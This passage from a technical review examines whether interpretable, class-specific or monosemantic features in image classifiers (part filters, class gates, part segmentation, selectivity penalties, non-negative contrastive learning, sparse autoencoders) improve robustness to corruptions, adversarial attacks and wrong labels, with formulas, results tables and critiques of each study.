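This loss would penalize some filters that detect easily named parts. A good wheel filter, for example, responds in two places on most cars, and it also responds to buses and bicycles. The method treats a shape that repeats across an object as a probable texture, and it assumes that classes do not share parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye count as different parts.

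### Location instability

Zhang and colleagues checked the filters with the overlap score from *Network Dissection*, applying it to each picture separately with a stricter cut-off of 0.2. In VGG-16 networks that each recognised one kind of animal, these filters matched their best-matching part in 77% of pictures on average, compared with 50% for ordinary filters.

The overlap score penalises a filter that has settled on a part without a name, such as the place where the tail joins the body. The researchers therefore also used a score called location instability, which needs only a few labelled landmarks, such as the centre of a bird's head. For each filter and landmark,

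instability = standard deviation, over pictures, of (distance from the filter's peak to the landmark ÷ the picture's diagonal)

The layer's score is the average over filters and landmarks, and lower is better. If the distances from a filter's peak to the head in three pictures are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 of the picture's diagonal, the filter's instability is 0.016. If the distances are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, its instability is 0.12.

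On a set of 11,800 bird photographs, interpretable filters lowered the instability of VGG-16 from 0.137 to 0.076. But the method also adds a layer to the network, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) later found in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* that adding an ordinary layer instead lowered instability to 0.097, about two thirds of that reduction. On another set of animal pictures, instability was 0.094 with masking alone and 0.096 when the filter loss was added. The loss did make filters more concentrated before masking, raising the share of a filter's activity that fell close to its peak from 37% to 57%.

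Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge the score's weaknesses. It assumes that an animal's parts stay at fixed distances from one another, which isn't true of snakes. For each landmark, it also uses only the 100 pictures that activate a filter most strongly, so it gives little information about ordinary pictures. A more serious problem for robustness is that a filter that responds to the grass at a cow's feet could get a good score, because the ground is always near the cow's legs.

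### Accuracy and attacks

The table gives clean accuracies in per cent for six kinds of animal. The last two rows give the average size of the change an attacker needed to fool networks that separate birds from random pictures.

| | VGG-M | VGG-S | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling six animals apart, ordinary | 81.9 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| Telling six animals apart, interpretable | 88.0 | 86.1 | 91.6 |
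| One animal against the rest, ordinary | 96.8 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| One animal against the rest, interpretable | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Change needed to fool, ordinary | 0.00302 | 0.00305 | 0.00293 |
| Change needed to fool, interpretable | 0.00243 | 0.00266 | 0.00280 |

Networks with interpretable filters were better than ordinary networks at telling six animals apart, but scored two to three points lower at picking out one animal. The ordinary networks appear to lack the extra layer that the interpretable ones have, so that layer may explain part of the gain on six animals.

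Interpretable filters can be more informative individually than ordinary ones even when the network that uses them is less accurate. Zhang and colleagues used the peak response of a single VGG-16 filter to separate birds from random pictures. Average accuracy was 82.4% for interpretable filters and 72.1% for ordinary ones. On the same task, the whole network's accuracy fell from 98.9% with ordinary filters to 96.5% with interpretable ones. One possible reason is that many interpretable filters respond to the same part. In the network for horses, for example, 75% of them matched the torso.

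The interpretable networks were less robust to attack. The change needed to fool them was 20% smaller for VGG-M, 13% smaller for VGG-S and 4% smaller for VGG-16. These differences are modest compared with the reported spread of around 0.0012 to 0.0015 in each figure, but all three are in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to their filters responding only to parts and ignoring textures, which leaves the network with less information to use. Neither paper tested corruptions, new backgrounds or any other natural shift.

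The method also assumes one object per picture, and when there are many classes, each gets only a few filters. The experiments left out residual networks, such as ResNet-50, because their shortcut connections mix the patterns of different filters.

*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) avoids some of these restrictions. It divides each layer's filters into groups and rewards the filters in a group for responding to the same area of a picture. The filters can learn any concept, including colours and scenes. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the number of different concepts with a matching filter, added up over five layers, rose from 130 to 185, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.5%. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.2 points, for VGG-16 on ImageNet. Most of the gain in AlexNet came from a penalty that only favours a few groups of weights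 over the rest, which gave 173 concepts when used alone.

They did not test robustness, but one of their experiments is relevant. They trained a small network to detect squares in pictures of red, green and blue shapes. With the new losses, the second layer had filters for 14 of the 15 possible colours, shapes and coloured shapes, compared with 10 under ordinary training. Colour was irrelevant to the task, so having more nameable filters does not show that a network has picked out the cues that matter.

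### One filter for one class

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, tie filters to classes rather than parts. They give every pair of class and filter a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each response in the last convolutional layer by the gate for the picture's true class. If four filters respond to a dog with 5, 5, 5 and 0, and the gates for "dog" are 1, 0.2, 0 and 1, later layers receive 5, 1, 0 and 0. The network must then recognise the dog from what is left. The full loss is

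loss = error without gates + λ₁ × error with gates + λ₂ × penalty for open gates

The penalty applies only when the gates' sum exceeds a set limit, and each filter must keep at least one gate fully open. In a small ResNet with 64 filters in that layer, each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes typically ended up with about six filters of its own, and the classes shared about four more. The network runs without the gates at test time because using them would require knowing the image's class.

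Clean accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The filters' active areas matched the outlines of animals better, so in those pictures the filters responded less to the background. However, the loss doesn't require this, and a filter that responds to snow could still count as specific to wolves.

When the researchers removed the filters tied to aeroplanes, the network could no longer recognise aeroplanes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to aeroplanes. The aeroplane filters therefore meet Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept, that removing the unit must do damage. The result also suggests that if fog stops the few filters for a class from responding, the other filters cannot take their place.

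Liang and colleagues tested class-specific filters against adversarial attacks, but not against fog or any other corruption. Two of the attacks used only the network's predicted probabilities. The first changes a single pixel, and it succeeded on 14% of pictures with ordinary filters and 2% with class-specific ones. The second searches for small local changes, and its success rate fell from 15% to 2%. The researchers used stronger attacks, which rely on the network's gradients, only to test whether a separate program could detect altered pictures from the network's features. With 2,000 training pictures per class, class-specific filters reduced that program's error on PGD attacks from 4.1% to 3.3%. Detecting an attack is useful, but it doesn't correct the network's wrong label.

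### Classifying from a map of parts

In the methods so far, the network learns which parts to use. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) instead train a network on pictures in which people have outlined every part. A segmenter first assigns each pixel to a part or to the background, then a tiny classifier predicts the class from the resulting map alone.

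They focus on two versions of the classifier. One shrinks the map of each part to a 4 × 4 grid. The other reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, two coordinates for its centre, and its spread in height and width. A dog might become a head at the upper left, a wide torso in the middle and four narrow legs below. The training loss combines both tasks:

loss = (1 − c) × classification error + c × segmentation error

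where c is between 0 and 1. The whole network has 26.7 million weights, against 25.6 million for the ResNet-50 it competes with. Both had adversarial training. In the TRADES version of it, the experimenter can trade clean accuracy against accuracy under attack.

These are results in per cent on Part-ImageNet, for attacks that shift each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255:

| Training | Network | Clean | Under attack |
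|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| PGD | Parts, 4 × 4 grids | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| PGD | Parts, five numbers each | 86.5 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 7.7 |
| TRADES | Parts, 4 × 4 grids | 90.9 | 19.8 |
| TRADES | Parts, five numbers each | 90.8 | 24.1 |

The TRADES rows compare networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, so better overall classification does not explain the gain of up to 16 points under attack. The gains on two other data sets were similar. With the five-number classifier, accuracy under attack rose from 52.5% to 63.0% for distinguishing people from vehicles in street scenes, and from 12.6% to 29.5% for classifying five classes of everyday object. Clean accuracy on the everyday objects also rose, from 80.2% to 88.5%.

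Sitawarin and colleagues also report that their networks relied less on texture than ResNet-50 and were more robust to simulated corruptions and changes of background, without any special training for these conditions. This is the best evidence for part detectors, but it is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' view that ignoring texture makes a network easier to fool.

The reason for the gain is less clear. It may be that every training picture comes with an outline of each part, which is far more information than a class label. *Feature Averaging* (2024) explains the success of part-based models the same way, and reports theory and experiments in which finer-grained supervision made classification more robust. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary network to predict the same outlines as a side task while letting it classify from its usual features. If it gained as much, the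 labels would explain the gain, rather than the layer of nameable parts.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) notes that researchers had tested such classifiers only on small data sets suited to parts. It also says the classifiers need many extra weights, though Sitawarin and colleagues' network has only 4% more than ResNet-50. Finally, it warns that a similar model, ROCK, may look more robust than it is because one of its steps blocks the gradients that attackers use. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem by making every step of their network differentiable.

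The background can still have some influence after it is removed from the map, because the segmenter takes the whole picture as input. It could label a leg as a cow's because the leg is on grass. The attacks show that this kind of error is possible. In the examples Sitawarin and colleagues examined, successful attacks left the shapes of the parts and their separation from the background intact, but changed the kind of object the parts were assigned to, and the tiny classifier then received the mislabelled map.

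### Raising and lowering class selectivity

All these methods change several things at once. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, come closer to changing just one. They add the class selectivity index, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to its favourite class than to the others, to the training loss:

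loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Suppose two networks have the same classification error of 1.0 but mean selectivities of 0.5 and 0.3. With α = 1 their losses are 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours the more selective network. With α = −2 the losses are 2.0 and 1.6, so training favours the less selective one. The loss averages selectivity within each layer and then across layers, so that the large late layers don't dominate. It excludes the final layer, because that layer's outputs have to be class-specific.

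The researchers trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They used 20 random seeds for each value of α, or five for ResNet-50.

Lower selectivity made the networks more robust to corruptions. ResNet-18's average accuracy over all corruptions and severities rose from 13.5% with α = 0 to 17% with α = −2. ResNet-18 improved on all 15 types of corruption, ResNet-50 on 14 of 15, and ResNet-20 on 14 of the 19 in the CIFAR-10 version. Raising selectivity did not help. ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted pictures stayed about level up to α = 1 and then fell, and ResNet-20's fell more sharply.

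Clean accuracy explains part of this, since less selective networks also tended to do better on clean pictures. Leavitt and Morcos therefore divided each network's accuracy on corrupted pictures by its clean accuracy, and the benefit of low selectivity mostly remained. In an earlier version of the study, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, lower selectivity still improved ResNet-18 on 12 of the 15 corruptions by this measure. Very selective networks sometimes scored well too, but probably only because their clean accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

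This is a stronger test than the others of whether class-specific units cause robustness to corruptions. The networks shared an architecture and training data, there were many seeds, and the same term with the opposite sign served as a control. If any restriction on the network were enough, a positive α should also have helped. The 17% figure slightly overstates the benefit because it is the best result from several values of α on the test pictures, but a steady trend over 20 seeds is unlikely to be luck.

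The ordinary ResNet-18 that Barbulescu and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet averaged 22.1% over 15 corruptions, well above the best low-selectivity network here. Differences in training settings between research groups can evidently have a larger effect than selectivity.

### Attacks and hard photographs

Under adversarial attacks that changed the picture very little, the less selective networks kept the lead they had on clean pictures. With larger changes, the more selective networks did better, under both FGSM and PGD. The pattern was less regular for the most selective versions of ResNet-20, which already had poor accuracy on clean pictures.

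A network can appear robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker, even though some changes to the picture would still fool it. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos computed attacks on networks with α = 0 and tested the other networks on the altered pictures. The selective networks still did better under strong attacks, so useless gradients cannot fully explain their robustness.

This does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose class-specific filters made networks easier to fool. They measured the size of the change needed to fool a network, which concerns small changes, and Leavitt and Morcos also found no advantage for selective networks at that scale. Zhang and colleagues also altered only the top layers and added masks. Liang and colleagues' results under attack agree better with those of Leavitt and Morcos.

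Leavitt and Morcos found that varying selectivity through α made little difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They used 2,957 of the photographs, from the 74 classes that also appear in Tiny ImageNet, and shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels. This is weak evidence that selectivity is irrelevant to natural shifts, because Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A regardless of their design.

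The researchers also made networks more robust and then measured their selectivity. AugMix is a training method that mixes several randomly altered copies of each picture and rewards the network for consistent answers. It lowered mean selectivity about as much as setting α to −0.1 or −0.2. Training on PGD attacks raised selectivity, and attacks with more steps raised it more. Some units stopped responding to anything during PGD training. These units have a selectivity index of 0, so the rise was clearest when they were excluded.

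Leavitt and Morcos conclude that lowering selectivity makes networks more robust and that making networks more robust lowers selectivity. The AugMix result supports only a weak version of this claim. AugMix changed selectivity far less than setting α to −2, the value that worked best, so lower selectivity is probably a small part of how AugMix makes networks robust.

### Why corruptions and attacks might differ

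Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out when a filter sums them, while an attacker's changes add up. The same applies to units that each carry a little evidence for a class. If corruption independently shifts each unit's response up or down by about 0.5, a class score based on one unit shifts by about 0.5, but a score based on the average of 100 units typically shifts by only about 0.05. An attacker can still shift that average by 0.5 by pushing every unit in the same direction.

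Leavitt and Morcos look to dimensionality to explain why spreading the evidence would make attacks worse. Dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which a layer's responses vary. Two units that always rise and fall together add only one direction. For each layer, the researchers counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation and divided by the maximum possible number.

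In less selective networks, responses varied along more directions, in the early layers of ResNet-18 and throughout ResNet-20. The researchers then subtracted each layer's responses to altered pictures from its responses to clean ones, and counted the directions along which the differences varied. Attacks disturbed the early layers in more directions than corruptions did, and both disturbed less selective networks in more directions. On this account, spreading class information over many units gives an attacker more directions to exploit.

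Two further measurements fit the account. The output of a less selective network changed more when pixels changed slightly. Its units were also more alike in how sensitive they were to changes in the picture, whereas in selective networks this sensitivity varied a good deal between units and between pictures. Units that respond reliably are presumably easier for an attacker to exploit.

These are still correlations, because changing α altered dimensionality, sensitivity and selectivity together, and Leavitt and Morcos did not vary dimensionality by itself. The attack behind the dimensionality results was also mild. It took 40 steps of 0.0001, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than about one brightness level out of 255. Leavitt and Morcos warn that their findings may be specific to their networks and data sets, and that applying the selectivity term to data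 with many classes is still an unsolved problem.

### Specific to a class, or easy to name?

The selectivity results are evidence against class-specific filters, but they do not show that interpretable filters in general make networks fragile. A detector for a part that several classes share, such as wheels, gets a low selectivity index even if it is easy to name. In a CIFAR-10 network, a perfect leg detector that responded equally to the six animal classes and not at all to the four vehicle classes would score only 0.29. A penalty on selectivity could push a network towards shared detectors like these, as well as towards filters that respond to mixtures nobody can name.

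Leavitt and Morcos measured only selectivity, so either could have happened in their networks. If the robust networks were full of leg and wheel detectors, the study would be evidence for one kind of interpretable filter over another. If they were full of mixtures, it would conflict with *Beyond Interpretability*, which reports that features with a single meaning do better on noisy images. Running *Network Dissection* on networks trained with different values of α would help show which happened.

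Zhang and colleagues' filters each respond to one part of one class. In a VGG-16 trained on six animals, the filters' average peak response was 949 on their own class and 82 on the others. Without the filter loss, the figures were 41 and 13. If we treat these figures as class means, selectivity is 0.84 with the loss and 0.52 without it. If Leavitt and Morcos's finding carries over, such filters should do worse in fog than filters for parts that several animals share, though both kinds are equally easy to name.

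## Do features with a single meaning help?

Leavitt and Morcos found that class-specific units do worse on corrupted pictures, but *Beyond Interpretability* reports that monosemantic features do better on them. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, are not the group that designed the part filters. The gains were large when most of the training labels were wrong. On sketches, restyled photographs and simulated corruptions, they were only about one to two points, and a later study of larger networks found more losses than gains.

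### Two ways to get monosemantic features

One of the methods they tested is non-negative contrastive learning, which Wang and colleagues introduced. Ordinary contrastive learning takes two altered copies of a picture, x and x⁺, along with some other pictures x⁻, and minimises

loss = −ln [exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) ÷ (exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) + Σ exp(f(x) · f(x⁻)))]

Here f(x) is the list of the output units' responses, and the dot means multiplying two lists unit by unit and adding up the results. The sum is over the other pictures. If the product is 4 between the two copies and 1 between one copy and the only other picture, the loss is 0.049. It drops to 0.018 if the second product falls to 0. The non-negative version uses the same formula but replaces every negative response with zero.

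Ruling out negative responses makes most units give zero for most pictures. Ordinary training can separate two pictures that both activate the same two units, because responses such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a product of 0. Without negative responses, the product can be 0 only if no unit is active on both pictures. Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of the units gave zero for any one picture, while ordinary contrastive features were almost never zero. Some units gave zero for every picture, including 86 of 512 in one case.

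The other method, the sparse autoencoder, leaves the trained network alone and translates its responses:

z = TopK(W₁(f(x) − b))

reconstruction = W₂z + b

loss = squared distance between the reconstruction and f(x)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose two units store three features in superposition, with wheels in the direction (1, 0), legs in (−0.5, 0.87) and wings in (−0.5, −0.87). A picture with prominent legs gives (−1, 1.74). The dot product of this with each direction is about −1 for wheels, 2 for legs and −1 for wings. With K = 1, TopK keeps only the 2 for legs, and the second step rebuilds 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−1, 1.74). A classifier that takes z as input now has a separate unit for legs.

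Sparse autoencoders usually have many more features than the layer has units. The one in *Beyond Interpretability* had 2,048 features for 2,048 units, and kept 256 features active. The extra features may not be essential, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, studied CLIP, a network that learns from pictures and their captions. Even when the autoencoder had only as many features as the layer had units, about 90% of its features responded to pictures that were more alike than those the original units responded to.

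Zhang and colleagues measured the semantic consistency of their features, which is the share of the pictures activating a unit that come from the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, the average was 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% for the autoencoder and 12.3% for non-negative training. But a unit that is active on every picture automatically scores 1%, because each class supplies 1% of the pictures. Ordinary contrastive features are almost never zero, so they get this score whatever they respond to. A unit can therefore score higher by being active on fewer pictures, as well as by having a clearer meaning. Even at 12.3%, almost 88% of the pictures that activate a typical unit come from outside its most common class, so these features are monosemantic only in comparison with the others.

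### Wrong training labels

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 without labels and froze it. They then trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads the frozen features, after randomly changing some of the training labels to other classes. These are its accuracies in per cent on correctly labelled test pictures:

| Share of training labels that are wrong | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
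|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 66.8 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| Non-negative training | 66.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 48.1 |

Clean accuracy was about equal. With 90% of labels wrong, non-negative training gained 13.6 points and the autoencoder gained 11.2. An earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives 13.7 and 11.5. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the gains were 9.6 and 2.6 points.

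A classifier can still learn from such labels because the wrong ones are spread over 99 classes. Each wrong label is on about 0.9% of dog pictures, while 10% are still labelled "dog", so the right label is eleven times as common as any other. A classifier will find the right label if it averages over many pictures, but not if it memorises individual ones.

This experiment tests overfitting rather than distribution shift, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, with no new lighting, cameras or backgrounds. The result matters to someone with unreliable labels, but it provides little evidence about how well a classifier handles unseen conditions such as fog.

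Other results fit this reading. When Zhang and colleagues also retrained the whole network with only 10% of the labelled pictures, keeping the responses non-negative lowered training accuracy from 88.5% to 83.6% and raised test accuracy from 49.2% to 52.9%, so the network memorised less and generalised better. Lachapelle and colleagues likewise found that disentangled features help most when examples are few.

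The benefit may come from the features being sparse rather than from each having a single meaning. With 90% of the labels wrong, the autoencoder's accuracy rose from 38.9% with 1,024 active features to 43.1% with 512 and 45.7% with 256. A useful control would rotate the responses at random and then keep only the 256 largest. Those features would be just as sparse, but few would have a single meaning. Zhang and colleagues did not include such a control.

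Classifiers that coped with wrong labels did rely on more consistent units. Boathouses had the highest accuracy of any class, and the unit that counted most towards that class responded mainly to boathouses. Jeans had the lowest accuracy, and their main unit responded to pictures of many classes. This is only a correlation, and jeans may simply be harder to recognise because they usually appear on people and among other objects.

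Accuracy also depends on where in the network the classifier's features come from. In contrastive learning, the network ends in an extra block called the projector, which researchers usually discard before they train a classifier. Zhang and colleagues kept it because non-negative training constrains only the projector's output. When they used the features from before the projector instead, accuracy with 90% wrong labels was 9.7% for ordinary training and 9.8% for non-negative training. The advantage disappeared when nothing forced the features to be monosemantic, which supports their explanation. However, keeping the projector raised the accuracy of ordinary features from 9.7% to 34.4%, a much bigger gain than monosemanticity gave.

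Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) expanded a set of standard methods with classifiers that use autoencoder features, then chose the best method for each task using validation data. Adding these classifiers did not improve average performance when labels were wrong, examples were scarce or one class was rare. The test with wrong labels is the weakest of the three, because the validation labels were also wrong and could have led to poor choices of method.

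### Noisy pictures, sketches and changed textures

For a real test of shift, Zhang and colleagues trained the linear probes with correct labels and changed the test pictures. The accuracies are again in per cent:

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| Uniform noise, strength 0.6 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
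| Gaussian noise, strength 0.4 | 42.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.6 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |

Non-negative training raised accuracy by 4.4 points under the strongest Gaussian noise and by 1.7 to 2.2 points on the last three sets. Its accuracy on clean images matched ordinary training's, so better overall classification does not explain the gains. The autoencoder raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points on those three sets. With about 5,000 sketches in these 100 classes, an accuracy near 24% has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the autoencoder's gain on sketches could be largely due to chance.

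Zhang and colleagues group the last three sets under "real-world distribution shift", but only the sketches are real-world images. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are simulated, and a program made Stylised ImageNet by repainting photographs with the textures of artworks. None of the tests uses photographs from a new place or camera, or breaks a link between class and background.

Wang and colleagues had already run the last three tests on features from before the projector:

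| Test pictures | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 34.5 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 19.6 | 21.2 |

Gains under shift of 0.9 to 1.6 points remain here, where the advantage with wrong labels disappeared. The gains therefore don't seem to depend on the classifier using monosemantic features. The small rise in clean accuracy suggests that non-negative training may improve the rest of the network in some other way.

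Across the two tables, ordinary features from before the projector did better on all three shifted sets than monosemantic features from after it. Discarding the projector, as most people do anyway, would therefore improve robustness more than making its output monosemantic.

### A toy model with two concepts

To explain their results, Zhang and colleagues use a simple model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues (2022). Each "picture" is a list of numbers, one per concept. Each number is 0 with probability 0.2 and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label is the concept with the largest number. A layer with fewer units than concepts can either represent one concept per unit and drop the rest, or blend several concepts in each unit.

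With 40 concepts and 20 units, a linear classifier scored 58% on blended features and 50% on single-concept features. One would expect 50% from a layer that has dropped half the concepts. Single-concept features did better when 90% of the training labels were wrong (31% versus 26%) and when noise was added to the test inputs (19% versus 16%).

For a proof, they reduce the model to two concepts and one unit. The label is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂ and 0 otherwise. The monosemantic unit outputs x₁ and the polysemantic one outputs x₁ − x₂. They measure how well a unit separates the classes by

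J = (gap between the two class means) ÷ (σ₀ × σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the unit's output within each class.

| Unit's output | Mean, label 0 | Mean, label 1 | σ₀ | σ₁ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.205 | 0.611 | 0.246 | 0.266 | 6.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.359 | 0.389 | 0.276 | 0.266 | 10.2 |

On clean labels, the polysemantic unit x₁ − x₂ separates the classes better because it carries both concepts that determine the label. Wrong labels mix the classes, which brings the class means together and widens the spread within each class. The spread grows more for x₁ − x₂ because its class means were further apart. When 25% of the labels are wrong, J is about 2.1 for both units, and with more wrong labels x₁ has the higher J. Input noise has a similar effect, since x₁ − x₂ picks up noise from two concepts and x₁ from only one. In that case, x₁ has the higher J once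 the noise's standard deviation passes about 0.55.

However, a higher J does not mean higher accuracy. The polysemantic unit's output, x₁ − x₂, is positive exactly when the label is 1, so a classifier with a threshold of 0 is always right. The best threshold for the monosemantic unit's output, x₁, is 0.375, which gives only 77% accuracy. Random label errors don't move either threshold as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, because the more common label on each side stays the more common one. Given enough training examples, a classifier trained with 40% of its labels wrong would still score 100% with the polysemantic unit and 77% with the monosemantic one.

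J also depends on the scale of the responses. Doubling every response doubles the gap but quadruples σ₀ × σ₁, which halves J. If we multiply x₁ − x₂ by 0.9, a classifier can use it just as well, but the J of x₁ − x₂ now stays above that of x₁ at every error rate below 50%. This dependence on scale also weakens the result for noisy inputs. The noise in x₁ − x₂ is 1.41 times as large as in x₁, but the gap between its class means is 1.84 times as large, so the signal is still stronger relative to the noise than it is in x₁.

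The theorem also leaves out the number of training examples, although wrong labels hurt a classifier most when it has too few examples to average them out. The simulation with 40 concepts may show a real advantage of this kind, but the theorem does not explain it. Each concept is also present in 80% of the toy pictures, whereas wheels and snow are missing from most photographs. The link between concepts and labels is the same in training and testing, so the model cannot represent a spurious cue such as grass.

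### Why do the class selectivity experiments disagree?

Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose when Leavitt and Morcos made units less specific to single classes, but accuracy on ImageNet-C also rose, by 1.9 points, when Zhang and colleagues made units more specific. Both studies used ResNet-18 and similar measures of interpretability. Suppose a unit responds equally to 8 of 100 classes and not at all to the others. Its semantic consistency is 12.5%, about the average for non-negative training. Its mean response to the other 99 classes is 7 ÷ 99 = 0.07 of its response to the top class, so its class selectivity index is (1 − 0.07) ÷ (1 + 0.07), or 0.87. A unit that responds equally to every class has a semantic consistency of 1% and a selectivity index of 0. Non-negative training therefore probably raised selectivity too.

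Weak responses can lower consistency much more than selectivity. A unit that gives 6 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.97 but a consistency of 1%. If the 0.1 becomes zero, selectivity rises to 1 and consistency to 100%. Non-negative training may help by setting weak responses to zero, which could also keep small disturbances from reaching the classifier. A selectivity term has little effect on a unit like this one because its selectivity is already close to 1.

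The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies changed different layers. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* describes a training term that acts on every layer except the output. Non-negative training constrains only the end of the projector, and the autoencoder changes nothing in the ResNet. Early filters detect edges and colours that are needed to recognise every class. ResNet-18 has only 64 filters in its first layer, so tying each to a single class would leave most of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes without one. The projector has 2,048 outputs for 100 classes, which leaves enough for specialised units. Neither study varied the layer, so this is still a guess. Applying the selectivity term only to the last layer before the output would test it.

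The studies also differ in how they use labels. Leavitt and Morcos trained with labels and used them to compute selectivity, while non-negative contrastive learning groups similar pictures without labels, so its units could learn a pattern that several classes share. But features with a single meaning can also help in supervised training. Wang and colleagues trained a network from scratch with labels and non-negative responses, and clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 76.1% to 78.6%.

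The benefits don't seem to require frozen features either. Zhang and colleagues retrained a whole network with 80% of the labels wrong, and non-negative responses raised its test accuracy from 32.7% to 46.2%. These experiments show that supervision and trainable layers don't remove the benefits for accuracy on clean pictures or for training with wrong labels. The findings conflict on corrupted pictures, but neither group reports how the supervised networks did on those.

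### Sparse autoencoders on larger networks

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, ran a broader test of shift. They attached autoencoders to three networks: CLIP, a ResNet that had learned only from ImageNet, and DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of pictures without labels. They then trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either the original features or the autoencoder's. The table shows how many points of accuracy the autoencoder added or removed:

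| Test pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| ImageNet-A | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| ImageNet-R | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features improve generalisation to new conditions. Their results don't support this as a general claim, since accuracy fell in seven of the twelve shifted tests, with an average change of −1.4 points. CLIP's gain on ImageNetV2 is about what we would expect from its higher clean accuracy. The largest change is DINOv2's loss of 8.8 points on paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

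These autoencoders penalized the size of their features instead of using TopK. When Olson and colleagues removed the penalty, accuracy was similar to that of the original features, so sparsity probably caused both the gains and the losses. One possible reason for the losses is that the autoencoders learned only from ImageNet photographs, so their features may not have captured patterns that matter mainly in drawings. Olson and colleagues suggest that the ResNet did worst because its own features were too specific to ImageNet. But the ResNet-18 in *Beyond Interpretability* also learned only from ImageNet pictures, and an autoencoder improved it slightly, so this can't be the full explanation.

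A sparse autoencoder can also guide training without supplying the features that the classifier reads. Training CLIP further on a particular task, known as fine-tuning, usually raises clean accuracy but often lowers accuracy under shift. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to prevent this by adding two penalties to the loss:

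λ₁ × ‖Δr − WΔs‖² + λ₂ × (mean activity of newly active features)

Δr is the change that fine-tuning makes to the network's responses to a picture, Δs is the change in the autoencoder's features, and W turns features back into responses. The first penalty is zero if the autoencoder's features can account for the whole change in responses. The second discourages activating features that were inactive on the same picture before fine-tuning. In the paper's example, CLIP misclassifies a fire engine as a pickup truck, and fine-tuning corrects this by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint", both of which were already active.

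The method matched or beat the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. But Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that a plain penalty on ‖Δr‖², the overall size of the change, recovers most of the robustness. Rotating the responses leaves that penalty unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favor directions that people can name. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the network close to its original state, and the autoencoder mainly adds control over which features change. Ordinary fine-tuning kept 19% of the original active features, while the plain penalty kept 67%.

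### Training directly for a single meaning

Newer work builds a score for monosemanticity into training. The score comes from Pach and colleagues, who rate a unit by how similar the pictures that activate it are:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ ÷ Σ aₙaₘ

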